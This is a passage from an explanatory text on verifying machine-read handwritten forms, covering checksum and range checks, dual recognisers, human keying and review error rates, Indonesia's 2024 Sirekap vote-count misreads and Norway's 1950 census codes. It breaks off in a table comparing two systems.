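Many forms contain a check that the writer has already worked out, such as a total. If a taxpayer enters 240 and 1,200 and writes a total of 1,440, the software can add the two lines and compare the result with the written total. A misread in any one of the three fields will make the two differ. The check misses an error that occurs in both a line and the total, as when 240 is read as 290 and 1,440 as 1,490. The writer's own arithmetic mistakes also make the check fail, so people will have to look at some fields that the machine read correctly. The total must be read from the paper, because one that the software calculates from its own readings will always agree with them.

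A range check tests whether a value lies between the lowest and highest possible. Suppose a polling station has 300 voters and a candidate received 84 votes, written as 084. Misreading one of the three digits can produce 27 wrong numbers, and only seven of them exceed 300. The check catches 884 but not 184, 34 or 89. It is good at finding the largest errors, which often do the most damage, but it finds few of the others.

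A lookup compares the reading with an outside record. If a register uses 200 million of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, a random wrong number belongs to somebody one time in five. The system can also require the date of birth on the form to match the register. If birth dates were spread evenly over 70 years, only about one in 25,000 of the wrong numbers that belong to somebody would also match on date of birth by chance. That proportion would be higher if the register gave neighbouring numbers to people born on the same day.

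Lists of permitted values can also repair readings. The software in *iOCR* (2022) matches the text of printed ballots with a dictionary of candidates. In one experiment with 1,000 ballots, a standard recogniser scored zero because it misread the contest number at the start of every line, but it scored 100% when the researchers ignored that character. A list of valid contest numbers makes such a fault easy to find. But software that silently chooses the nearest entry can turn an obvious misread into a believable one, and a dictionary can't confirm a write-in name it doesn't contain.

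### An amount in figures and in words

A cheque gives its amount in figures and again in words. If a recogniser reads 1,250 as 7,250, the words still begin with "one thousand". The two readings would agree only if it also mistook "one" for "seven", which look nothing alike. Misreads of the figures and the words should therefore be nearly independent, unless a crease or a bad scan damages both.

The words also come from a small vocabulary. Thirty are enough for every whole amount below a million, although some are easy to confuse, such as "six" and "sixty". Many people write the cents as a fraction in figures, so the words can be used to check only the dollars.

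Suppose the software misreads the amount in figures on 2% of cheques and the amount in words on 5%. If these errors are independent, both readings are wrong on 0.1% of cheques. A bank that accepts only matching amounts would have at most 1,000 unflagged misreads in a million cheques, compared with 20,000 if it read only the figures. The number would probably be far lower, because the two wrong amounts would also have to match. People would have to check the cheques where the two readings differ, which would be about 7% of the total.

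Comparing the amount in words with the amount in figures would reveal cheques on which the writer put two different amounts. Under British and American law, the words take priority when the two differ. A system that reads only the figures, as the LeNet-5 cheque reader did, can therefore record the wrong amount even if it reads them correctly.

### A second recogniser

Most fields appear only once on a form, but a second recogniser can read any of them again. The system accepts a field if the two answers match and sends it to a person if they differ.

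If one recogniser misreads 10,000 fields and a second has an independent error rate of 1%, both will be wrong on 100 of those fields, and on some of the 100 they will give different wrong answers. If the recognisers instead share 80% of their errors, they will give the same wrong answer on 8,000 fields.

| Per million fields | One recogniser | Two with independent errors | Two that share 80% of errors |
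|---|---|---|---|
| Fields on which they differ | – | about 19,800 | 4,000 |
| Unflagged misreads | 10,000 | at most 100 | 8,000 |

The pair of recognisers with shared errors can look better than the independent pair because it agrees more often. It agrees on 99.6% of fields, compared with 98% for the independent pair, so it sends about a fifth as many fields to people for checking. To detect the shared errors, an office has to key a sample of fields by hand and count how many of the first recogniser's misreads the second one repeats.

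Two recognisers can make the same error if they had similar training or read the same image. If both were trained on American digits, both may read a European 1 as a 7. Even products from different companies may have been trained on the same public collections of handwriting. A conventional recogniser and a vision-language model (VLM) probably share fewer errors, because the conventional one relies less on patterns of language. Both will still read the false 8 that a Xerox machine put in the image, and neither can recover a digit that the software cut off at the edge of a box. A new scan of the paper can expose faults in the first image.

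Jha (2026), in *RaV-IDP*, proposes a second reading in place of confidence scores, which don't measure whether the output matches the page. The system keeps an unaltered image of each piece of text, reads it again and compares the two results. Jha argues that this comparison catches errors even when a recogniser is consistently wrong, but that is true only if the second reading doesn't repeat the mistake.

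The system's limit is also too loose for numbers. It scores text as one minus the character error rate between the two readings and by default accepts scores of 0.85 or higher. If two readings of a nine-digit number differ in one digit, the score is 8/9, or 0.89, and the system accepts the number. That limit may be reasonable for a paragraph, but a person should check any identity number or amount on which the readings differ. Jin and colleagues at OCBC used agreement between two VLMs as just one of their 34 measurements.

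### Indonesia's 2024 vote count

A vote count has no check digit, but a polling station can't have more votes than voters. In Indonesia's election of 14 February 2024, the public saw thousands of wrong readings, including many that broke this rule.

Staff at 823,236 polling stations in Indonesia counted the ballots by hand and wrote the results on large paper forms. They photographed the forms with a phone app called Sirekap, which read the digits. The General Elections Commission, or KPU, put the unverified readings on its website next to the photos. Anindya (2024), in *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election*, quotes a polling official who had only a training document to prepare with because the app wasn't ready.

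Errors appeared on election day. *KPU admits Sirekap app inaccurately reads vote data* (Reliubun, 2024) describes a station in Cianjur, West Java, where people counted 112, 84 and 17 votes for the three presidential candidates, but the website showed 222, 884 and 817. The website's total was therefore 1,923 votes instead of 213.

The election ethics council, DKPP (2024), later examined six other stations. Bawaslu, the state body that supervises elections, supplied the council with a comparison that contained these errors:

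| Location of the station | Votes on the form | Votes on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Hutuo, Gorontalo | 39 | 839 |
| Sei Mencirim, North Sumatra | 47, 167 and 29 | 7, 757 and 24 |
| Kotasan, North Sumatra | 130 | 830 |
| Bantur, East Java | 136 | 136,188 |
| Pulo Gebang, Jakarta | 74 and 16 | 748 and 160 |
| Banda Masen, Aceh | 173 | 73 |

A limit of 300 votes would have caught five of these nine figures and flagged five of the six stations. At the station in Aceh, however, the software recorded 173 votes as 73, which is a plausible number. Only a comparison with the station's total or the photo could have revealed that error. A complainant chose the six stations, so they probably contain more conspicuous errors than most stations.

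In several cases, the software put an 8 in front of a two-digit number. It may have read a mark or part of the printed box as a digit, but the commission's explanations were more general. Its expert at the Constitutional Court, IT professor Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, blamed differences in handwriting, phone camera quality and folded paper. According to the court's report, *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (MKRI, 2024), he put the recogniser's accuracy at 99% but said it reached at most 93% in practice.

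A Sirekap developer told Anindya that the team had trained the software on MNIST and on handwriting the team had collected. This training data was broader than MNIST alone, which prepared a network poorly for the Bihar forms, but the software still had to read photos from hundreds of thousands of polling stations.

### How many polling stations had errors

The commission published several counts, which differ in date and scope:

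| Date in 2024 | Polling stations | What the commission counted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 2,325 | Presidential results with known errors, out of 358,775 stations uploaded |
| 19 February | 1,223 | Presidential results still wrong, out of 586,646 uploaded |
| 19 February | 4,167 | Legislative results with errors |
| 27 February | 154,541 | Presidential results corrected since 15 February |

The first count, about 0.65% of the stations uploaded by then, comes from Rumah Pemilu's *KPU Acknowledges Mistake in Sirekap Data Conversion* (2024). The commission had begun corrections by the time it gave the second count of 1,223, or 0.2%. VOI's *KPU Says 1,223 TPS Still Wrong Conversion Of Presidential Election Results* (2024) quotes a commissioner who described these as the stations with errors at 8:52 that day. The two counts are therefore compatible. The difference between them, 1,102, isn't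 necessarily the number of stations corrected, because another 228,000 had uploaded results in the meantime and some of these may have added new errors.

The sources are inconsistent on some details. The ethics council's ruling connects the 1,223 stations with a press conference on 15 February, but its own exhibits date the figure to 19 February. VOI's breakdown adds up to only 1,163 stations. For the legislative elections, Jakarta Globe's *Technical issues cause discrepancies in vote counting machine data* (2024) reports 4,167 stations, while Anindya gives "more than 1,500".

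The count of 154,541 stations is much harder to reconcile with the others. VOI's *KPU Has Corrected The Anomaly Data For The 2024 Presidential Election* (2024) defines these as stations where the votes in Sirekap differed from the paper form. They make up about a quarter of the stations that had uploaded results by then. If that is right, the earlier counts included only a small share of the mismatches.

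Marsudi's estimate of 93% accuracy makes the larger figure plausible. If the software read 93% of the candidates' vote counts correctly and errors were independent, it would misread at least one of the three counts at about 20% of stations (1 − 0.93³). Marsudi didn't specify whether the 93% applied to digits, vote counts or forms, so this is only a rough comparison. But in all three cases, 93% accuracy would mean errors at far more than 0.2% of stations.

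### Who noticed the errors

The commission's chair, Hasyim Asy'ari, said on 15 February that Sirekap detected conversion errors and that the commission was monitoring them. At the ethics hearing in June, the commission conceded that it could not know about errors the system missed. Its early error counts therefore include only the errors that Sirekap flagged.

Ted Hilbert, who heads the constitutional rights group YAKIN, told Anindya that the app lacked basic safeguards, such as automatic rejection of votes above the number of registered voters. The published figure of 136,188 votes at one station supports him, since any limit that existed didn't keep that value off the website. The commission's claim that the system detected errors could also be true, because software can flag an impossible value and still publish it. Several days after the vote, an election office in East Jakarta was still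 correcting what it called extreme data, such as 800 votes at a station with 300 registered voters (VOI, *KPU Finds Disadvantage Of The 2024 Election Sirekap Data*, 2024).

Polling staff could see the errors but couldn't correct the presidential results. They could only mark whether a reading matched the form, and the regency or city office had to make any correction. The commission said this restriction protected the original results, but it let local staff edit the legislative results. DKPP ruled that the difference was unjustified and could make people suspect unfairness. The commission eventually assigned 500 employees, in three shifts, to correct readings by hand.

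The website showed each photo beside the reading, so anyone could check a station's figures. Hilbert said the commission corrected many errors only after they had spread on social media. The volunteer group Kawal Pemilu documented about 7,681 discrepancies. Another group, JagaSuara, found errors in the presidential results of about 19,000 stations. It announced on 2 April that the commission had corrected 3,075 of them and left 16,095 uncorrected, according to Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024).

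JagaSuara counted far fewer corrected stations than the commission's 154,541. Either the volunteers missed most of the corrections or the commission's definition was broader. JagaSuara found that the corrected errors were extreme and the remaining ones fairly small. People tend to notice when 884 votes are recorded at a small polling station, but not when 173 is recorded as 73.

### The fraud allegations and the official result

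Many of the errors that spread online inflated the vote count of Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency by a landslide. The two losing candidates made Sirekap a central issue in their lawsuits. VOI's *KPU Chairman Concerning Misinput In Sirekap* (2024) reports that Hasyim apologised for the errors but denied any intention to manipulate the results. He said the figures on the uploaded forms would be treated as correct.

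JagaSuara's comparison doesn't suggest that the software favoured Prabowo. All three candidates gained votes overall, and he gained the fewest:

| Candidate | Votes added by errors | Votes removed by errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anies Baswedan | 493,276 | 78,740 | 414,536 |
| Prabowo Subianto | 472,155 | 329,680 | 142,475 |
| Ganjar Pranowo | 394,990 | 32,757 | 362,233 |

Rumah Pemilu gives a net gain of 324,536 for Anies, which doesn't match the other figures in its article. The table shows the corrected figure.

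Random misreads can produce gains like these without any fraud. Of the 24,833 wrong vote counts, 13,801 were lower than the form, by an average of 32 votes, and the rest were higher, by an average of 123. A candidate with 17 votes can lose at most 17 to a misread but can gain 800 from a false leading digit, so candidates with few votes gain more overall. However, comparing the website with the forms can't reveal fraud in what officials wrote on the forms.

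Suspicion extended to the legislative election. Kompas' *PPP votes down, PSI up, KPU* (2024) reports a complaint from Muhammad Romahurmuziy of the Islamic party PPP, whose total in Sirekap had fallen in late February. He pointed out that a rival party, PSI, had gained 19,000 votes from 110 stations within two hours, an average of 173 per station. The commission told the public to wait for the official count because Sirekap could not serve as a reference. This was legally correct but did little to explain why the commission was publishing the figures.

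On 13 February, the day before the vote, Bawaslu asked the commission about mismatches between photos and readings and about errors that staff couldn't correct. Four days later, it advised the commission to keep publishing the photos but stop showing the vote figures until the software could read the forms accurately. The commission stopped updating the preliminary results on 6 March, when it had data from less than 80% of stations.

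The official result came from a manual count that officials added up in stages, from the polling station to the national level. A commission official told the court that Sirekap supplied the initial data for those stages, so Marsudi's testimony at the same hearing that the result would have been the same without Sirekap is slightly too strong. But the rules required officials to correct Sirekap if it differed from the paper results, and party witnesses and supervisors attended the meetings.

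The court had taken a similar position in 2019, when people typed in the results and the losing candidate alleged manipulation. It held that data entry errors did not annul the result, according to The Jakarta Post's *Data entry errors do not annul poll results* (2019). Suspicion of manipulation therefore predated the switch from typists to software, although the software made more conspicuous errors.

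On 22 April 2024, the Constitutional Court rejected both lawsuits. Anindya reports that the court found no evidence of fraud but wanted an independent body to audit Sirekap before its next use. Marsudi had opposed a forensic audit because he saw no sign of a crime, but he told the court that in future people must verify the readings before publication. In August, DKPP gave six commissioners a formal warning for failing to ensure the accuracy of the published data.

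According to the ruling, the software also affected the paper record. Officials normally correct a form by striking out the wrong figure, writing the right one and initialling the change. Sirekap couldn't read these corrections, so the commission had staff cover wrong figures on the main form with correction fluid. The strikethroughs remained only on the copies.

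## How well people key and review

Indonesia's election commission assigned 500 employees to correct the software's readings by hand. The number of errors left after such work depends on how many of the software's misreadings people notice and how often they misread or mistype a field themselves.

### Error rates in keying

Much of the evidence on keying comes from medical research, where staff copy data from paper forms into databases. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, collected 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled the results of 84 of them after removing outliers. They divided the number of wrong values by the number of values inspected. These are the results, in per cent:

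| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person keys (single entry) | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.04 to 6.50 |
| Two people key, a third resolves differences (double entry) | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.33 |
| Software reads characters or tick boxes | 0.74 | 0.21 to 1.60 | 0.02 to 3.58 |
| Staff extract values from patient records | 6.57 | 5.51 to 7.72 | 0.70 to 27.84 |

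Extraction from patient records probably has the highest error rate because staff have to find a value in the notes and interpret it before entering it. The interval for software is wide enough to include the whole interval for single entry.

An error rate of 0.29% means 2,900 wrong values in a million. If errors are independent, about 8% of forms with 30 fields contain at least one error after single entry, and about 4% after double entry. But only eight of the papers had a comparison group. The others reported an error rate along with their medical results. Teams that use double entry may also be more careful in other ways, so some of the difference may come from that care. Garza and colleagues add that the way errors are counted can change an error rate by a factor of two or more, and that teams with poor results are less likely to publish them.

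The pooled error rate for single entry is close to the 0.3% assumed in the earlier cost example. That figure is too low for fields the software rejects. Conklin put the keying error rate for those fields at about 5% in the 2000 US census, using a strict definition of error.

Error rates also vary between offices that do the same work. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* covers four study sites where staff keyed the data twice. Comparing the two versions exposed errors in 0.015% and 0.027% of the values at two sites, but in 1.5% and 2.1% at the other two. At one of the worse sites, about 23,000 errors affected the records of 659 people, an average of about 35 each. Random slips would have been spread more evenly, so a repeated fault, such as a keyer following the wrong rule, seems more likely.

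Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared people and software on the same questionnaires from 200 Danish hip patients. Most answers were ticked boxes, but 99 of the questionnaires also had a handwritten number from 0 to 100 for the patient's state of health. Single entry got two of these numbers wrong, double entry one, and the software three, even though it had passed 20 of the 99 to a person. These errors are too few to rank the three methods on handwriting. The software's true error rate, for example, could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.6%.

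The result for tick boxes is clearer. Single entry produced eight errors in about 21,600 boxes, while double entry and the software produced one each. However, Paulsen and colleagues checked the paper forms only when the three methods disagreed, so a mistake made by all three would have counted as correct.

### Typing twice or looking twice

Someone who has typed a form once can check it by looking it over or by typing it again. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods for entering 30 data sheets, each with six types of data. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and compared the entries with the paper by eye, and the third typed it twice (double entry). The students who checked by eye left 2,958% more errors than those who used double entry, or about 31 times as many, and did not do significantly better than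 those who typed once without checking.

Some of these errors changed the statistical results. Two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and some students' values were wrong by more than 0.40.

In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) tested checking separately from the original typing. They entered 680 values from 20 data sheets, planted errors among them, and asked 38 students to find the errors. Students who typed the data again left an average of 0.47 errors. Those who followed the screen while someone else read the sheet aloud left 1.14, and those who compared the screen with the sheet by eye left 12.42. Only seven students worked with a reader, too few for a reliable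 comparison with the other two groups.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to the help people get in finding errors. Someone who checks by eye can approve a value without really comparing it with the paper, and nobody will notice. Typing the value again requires looking at the paper for every field, and the software then finds every difference between the two entries. A typing error goes undetected only if both entries contain the same wrong value.

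People can still make mistakes when they correct the mismatches found by comparing two entries. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues gave 412 students a similar search for planted errors. Double entry was again the most accurate method, but some errors remained. In every case, the student had made the two entries match each other instead of the sheet, and some students introduced new errors this way. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, as many medical studies already do.

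Double entry was also slower than solo reading aloud, in which one person speaks each value on the sheet while checking the screen. Solo reading aloud was less accurate than double entry but often much more accurate than reading aloud with a partner. An office that can't use double entry could check its most important fields this way.

These results come from students, and professional keyers may do better with every method. But Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paid professionals also left fewer errors with double entry than with reading aloud. A more important limit is that the planted errors were plain differences between the screen and the sheet, so the experiments are a poor guide to handwriting that many people would misread in the same way.

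### Misreadings that two keyers share

Suppose each keyer makes a random slip in 0.2% of fields. In a million fields, both keyers slip on only about four. Suppose another 1,000 fields each contain a 7 that four out of five people read as a 1. In 640 of these fields, both keyers enter a 1, so double entry accepts the wrong value. They disagree on another 320. If the adjudicator sees the same image and is equally likely to misread it, about 256 of these will also end up wrong.

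In this example, single entry would leave about 2,800 errors (2,000 slips and 800 misreadings). Double entry would leave about 900 if the adjudicator resolved all the slips correctly. It would remove practically all the slips, but misreadings would rise from 800 to 896 because the adjudicator sides with the majority.

The pooled medical figures fit this pattern. If two keyers each had an independent error rate of 0.29%, both would be wrong on about eight fields in a million, but the pooled rate for double entry is 1,400 in a million. Shared misreadings and badly resolved differences are likely reasons for the gap, and pooling different studies may also contribute.

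*Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model to automatically transcribe* (Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues, 2021) describes an occupation code from a Norwegian census project that a transcriber entered as 533. The software correctly read it as 555. The writer had put the top strokes of the 5s slightly too high and too far to the right. People who don't know the material wouldn't recognise this habit, so two newcomers could easily both enter 533.

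Comparing two entries can't reveal how many errors remain where both keyers typed the same wrong value. The West African project reports that correcting mismatches reduced its error rates to 0% at all four sites, but that figure covers only the differences that double entry found.

### Ways to show a reviewer the machine's reading

When software has already read a field, an office can choose how much of the machine's answer to show the person who checks it.

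The simplest screen shows the image with the machine's reading beside it. The reviewer presses a key to accept the reading or types a correction. If the machine is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer types only one field in 50. But this method resembles the visual checking that worked badly in the student experiments, because accepting a wrong value takes no more effort than accepting a correct one.

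Ten transcribers in the Norwegian project labelled 30,000 training images by confirming or correcting the code an existing network had supplied for each one. Any misread they overlooked would have entered the training data as a correct label. If the developers then tested a new network on labels made the same way, the test could count the same mistake as correct.

In blind keying, a person types each field without seeing the machine's reading, and software compares the two. The machine replaces one of the two keyers in double entry. If the machine misreads 2% of fields and the keyer gets 0.3% wrong, the two differ on about 2.3% of fields, which go to an adjudicator. Blind keying saves less labour than prefilled review because someone has to type every field. It prevents the machine's reading from influencing the keyer, though an adjudicator who knows which value came from the machine may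 still favour that value. The comparison can't catch a European 1 that both the keyer and the machine read as a 7.

A third design shows the operator single characters instead of whole fields. Shepard's 1990s patent, *Enhanced batched character image processing*, describes software that collects every character it has read as a 0 from a batch of forms and displays up to 200 of them on one screen, in ten rows of 20. It does the same for each other digit. The operator looks for a character that doesn't belong, such as an untidy 2 among the 0s, then types its position and the right digit. The software keeps track of where each image came from, so it can correct the field.

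A grid makes some errors easy to see, because a 2 stands out among 199 zeros. The operator also doesn't have to read and compare long numbers. But an unusual 7 may look like a normal 1 to someone who can't see the writer's other digits. The grid also doesn't show when a number has lost a digit or when the software has read the wrong box. Shepard lets the operator enter a code for "I don't know", which brings up the image of the whole field later. This helps with characters the operator doubts, but not with misread ones that look normal.

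The student experiments suggest that blind keying would catch the most errors of the three, but the students checked values typed by people rather than values read by a machine. Machine misreads tend to involve ambiguous shapes, and retyping the field helps less when the keyer misreads the shape too.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny, or to trust it over one's own judgement. On a form, a prefilled 1 may lead a reviewer to read an ambiguous stroke as a 1 before she has considered a 7. After a few hundred correct readings, she may also start to press the accept key out of habit.

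Even without a machine's suggestion, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in artificial images of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If these miss rates applied to the review of 10,000 fields, the results would be:

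| Readings that are wrong | Misreads before review | Share missed | Misreads after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

A better recogniser still leads to better data. But when misreads fall from 1,000 to 100, those left after review fall only from 160 to 30. An office that measured its reviewers with a poor recogniser would therefore overestimate the share of misreads they would catch with a good one.

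Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation, which is that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop looking sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that people's attention drifts more often when targets are rare. Either could plausibly affect a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct birth dates.

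Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just learned to inspect luggage. Specialists who read mammograms missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

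People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects 1s that the machine read as 7s might similarly overlook a missing digit if only one field in 10,000 has that error.

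The people in these studies were searching pictures, so the figures may not apply to forms. Miss rates may be lower for single fields, because a reviewer knows where the value is and has only a few characters to compare, while a target could be anywhere in a picture. Grids of characters are more like the laboratory task. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other disciplines, and conclude that checking scanned data by eye is probably less effective than automatic checks during data entry.

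The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was to include short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. It also led people to report more targets that weren't there, which on a form would mean changing correct values to wrong ones.

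Confidence thresholds may help here because they concentrate the errors in the rejected fields. In the 1,000-field example at the start, 64 of the 200 rejected readings were wrong, or about one in three, compared with 16 of the 800 accepted ones, or one in 50. People who review only rejected fields therefore see misreads often, but those who check accepted fields seldom see one and so are most likely to miss the misreads that the software failed to flag.

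### What a second reviewer adds

If m is the share of readings that are wrong and d is the share of these that a reviewer catches, the share still wrong after review is

m × (1 − d)

If the misread rate is 2% and a reviewer catches 70% of misreads, the remaining misread rate is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%. If a second reviewer independently catches 70% of what remains, the rate falls to 0.006 × 0.3 = 0.0018, or 0.18%.

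The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose a reviewer also spoils 0.1% of the correct readings. With 2% misreads, this raises the final error rate from 0.6% to about 0.7%, so the review is still worthwhile. But if the recogniser misreads only 0.1% of fields, the reviewer leaves 0.03% of fields wrong and adds another 0.1%, which would make the data slightly worse than before the review.

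The assumption of independence matters more for the second reviewer. Suppose that a quarter of the misreads are hard to see and each reviewer catches only 10% of them. If reviewers catch 90% of the others, the average catch rate is still 70%. In a million fields with 20,000 misreads, these numbers would remain:

| Number of reviewers | All misreads equally hard to catch | A quarter are hard to catch |
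|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 540 | 3,660 |

The first reviewer catches the same number of misreads in both cases. But in the second case, three-quarters of the 6,000 she misses are hard ones. The second reviewer catches only 30% of those 6,000, which leaves an error rate of 0.42%, compared with 0.18% in the first case. A third reviewer catches just 13% of the remainder. A manager who knows only the average catch rate of 70% can't tell which case applies.

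Laboratory evidence suggests that some misses repeat. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. For one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. For another type, repeated misses were no more common than expected by chance. The same person looked both times, so the figures don't show how often two different people would miss the same target.

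An office can measure how often two reviewers miss the same misreads by having both check the same sample without seeing each other's decisions. A third person then establishes the correct values from the paper. If each reviewer misses 30% of the misreads independently, both would miss 9%. In the example with hard misreads, both would miss 21%. The first reviewer's decisions also have to stay hidden from the second in daily work, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a field has a reason to look less carefully.

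### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A supervisor who counts only corrections can't tell how many errors the reviewers missed. A reviewer who corrects few fields may have received good readings or may have stopped paying attention. The supervisor can distinguish these cases by planting errors and checking whether the reviewer corrects them.

Suppose a supervisor hides 100 wrong readings in a large batch, and the reviewers find 70. They also correct 1,400 real misreads. If they catch real and planted errors equally often, there were about 2,000 real misreads (1,400 / 0.7), and about 600 remain. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could reasonably be from 60% to 79%, so between about 370 and 930 misreads could remain.

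Shepard's patent builds this measurement into the character grids. The software displays an occasional image, such as every 500th or 1,000th, twice, once in the correct group of digits and once in a wrong one. The operator isn't told which copies are false, and the software keeps them out of the finished data. At set intervals, it shows her how many planted errors she found. If she missed too many, she has to review the last part again, and a supervisor steps in if repeated attempts fail.

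Shepard reports tests on handwritten numbers in which the recogniser had misread 2% of the characters. Each batch had 5,000 characters and ten planted errors, and two operators had to repeat about one batch in five. He puts the final accuracy at 99.98% per character but advises users to assume only 99.95%.

To raise accuracy from 98% to 99.98%, the operators must have caught 99% of the misreads. Even the cautious figure of 99.95% requires them to have caught 97.5%. Both rates are far higher than the search experiments suggest, and they come from the inventor's own tests. Repeated reviews and the grid layout may explain part of the difference. At 99.95% accuracy per character, about 4,500 in a million nine-digit numbers would still contain an error if errors were independent.

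Ten planted errors provide little evidence about a single batch. An operator who catches only 80% of errors will find all ten in about one batch out of nine. To show a catch rate of 99% with 95% confidence, she would have to find all of 299 planted errors. The software can collect this evidence over many batches, but by then her attention may have changed.

Planted errors also need to be as hard to see as real ones. Shepard suggests using typical confusions, such as showing a 4 among the 9s. But an ordinary 4 picked by the software will usually be clear, while the 4s that the recogniser mistook for 9s tend to look like 9s. Reviewers will then find a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones, and the estimate of the errors that remain will be too low. An office could avoid much of this bias by planting real misreads found on earlier forms.

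Finding more planted errors doesn't necessarily mean reviewers find more real ones. In the patent's test, the planted errors raised the share of wrong characters only from 2% to 2.2%, too little to make errors feel common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that planted cases do not improve detection compared with a second reader. The evidence therefore supports using planted errors to measure reviewers more than using them to replace a second reviewer.

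### The Norwegian occupation codes

Pedersen and colleagues, most of them at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, wanted to add 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census to a historical population register. Census officials had written a three-digit code for each person's occupation on the form, usually in red pencil. The researchers had to decide how much human work to devote to these codes.

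Their software cut the scanned forms into cells but failed on about 7% of the questionnaires. The rest produced 7.3 million images, 5 million of them blank. For the images with writing, the researchers required an accuracy of about 97%, which they regarded as the level of a human transcriber. They also required that people check fewer than 100,000 codes and that each code be as common in the results as in the training data. The 3% error rate they attributed to human transcribers is about ten times the pooled rate for single entry in medical research.

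The first network that Pedersen and colleagues applied to the whole census seemed to meet the requirements for accuracy and manual work on a sample labelled by professional transcribers. But on the full census it returned some common codes too often and many rare ones too seldom. They trained another network to tell the sampled images from other census images, and it did so surprisingly well, although people could see no difference. They believe the sampled pages were worn from frequent use. They drew their new sample of 30,000 images from the whole census and switched to a line recogniser trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

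The system sent a code to a person if any character's confidence score was below 0.65. Pedersen and colleagues chose this threshold because the error rate fell quickly over the first 3% to 4% of codes sent to people and more slowly after that. With this threshold, the system sent about 68,000 codes, or 2.93%, to people.

The researchers checked 3,000 other images by hand to test the threshold. The network had misread 131 of them, often confusing 1 with 4 or 2 with 8. Some codes had been crossed out and replaced with new ones, and some were illegible to people too. From this sample, they estimated that the network would have misread about 37,900 of the 68,000 codes sent to people and read the other 30,100 correctly. Reviewers would therefore see a misread in more than half of the images, so they would have little reason to expect every reading to be correct.

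But most of the misreads were never flagged for review. The percentages correspond to about 88 flagged images in the sample of 3,000, and 49 of those 88 were misread. The other 82 misreads had passed the threshold. Across the whole collection, that would be about 63,000 unflagged misreads, or 2.8% of the accepted codes, which is consistent with the reported accuracy of 97%.

Pedersen and colleagues give no measured error rate for the manual work. The reviewers received only about 37% of the misreads, because the rest had passed the threshold for automatic acceptance. If they corrected every misread they received, about 2.7% of all the codes would still be wrong. If they caught only 70%, another 11,400 errors would remain, raising the total to 3.2%.

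The researchers expect the remaining errors to affect rare occupations most. The network often replaced a rare code with a common one, a problem they consider more or less impossible to solve. Both codes are valid, so a format check cannot catch the error, and reviewers do not see images that the network read with high confidence. The overall distribution of codes still looks right because the smallest groups make up only about 0.5% of the data. The errors will hardly affect a count of farmers, but a study of an occupation with 50 members may miss several of them.

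## Testing a reading system before and during use

The Norwegian researchers had to draw a new sample because their first one did not represent the whole census. A buyer who tests a reading system on the supplier's examples, or on whichever old forms are easiest to find, risks the same problem.

### Designing an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a trial that a system must pass before an organisation relies on it. A sound test starts with a random sample of the organisation's own recent forms, scanned on its own equipment. Staff should leave creased and faint forms in the sample because removing them can change the result, as it did when Wilson and colleagues compared two commercial recognisers on cleaned and uncleaned images.

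The test also needs reference answers, which should come from double entry by people who can't see the machine's reading. NIST produced the reference answers for its 1994 census test in much the same way.

The organisation should decide beforehand which differences count as errors. Numbers have to match exactly, but words can differ slightly. The Census Bureau compared two keyers' versions of a written answer by counting the letters with tall strokes, those with tails and those with neither. It accepted small differences in longer words. Wilson and colleagues report that this apparently worked well for keyers but that nobody had shown that it suited OCR. A recogniser that read every n as a u would pass this check, because neither letter has a tall stroke or a tail.

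The two most important results are the error rate among accepted fields and the straight-through rate. Average accuracy can favour the wrong product, as this invented test of two systems shows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in the test | 10,000 | 10,000 |
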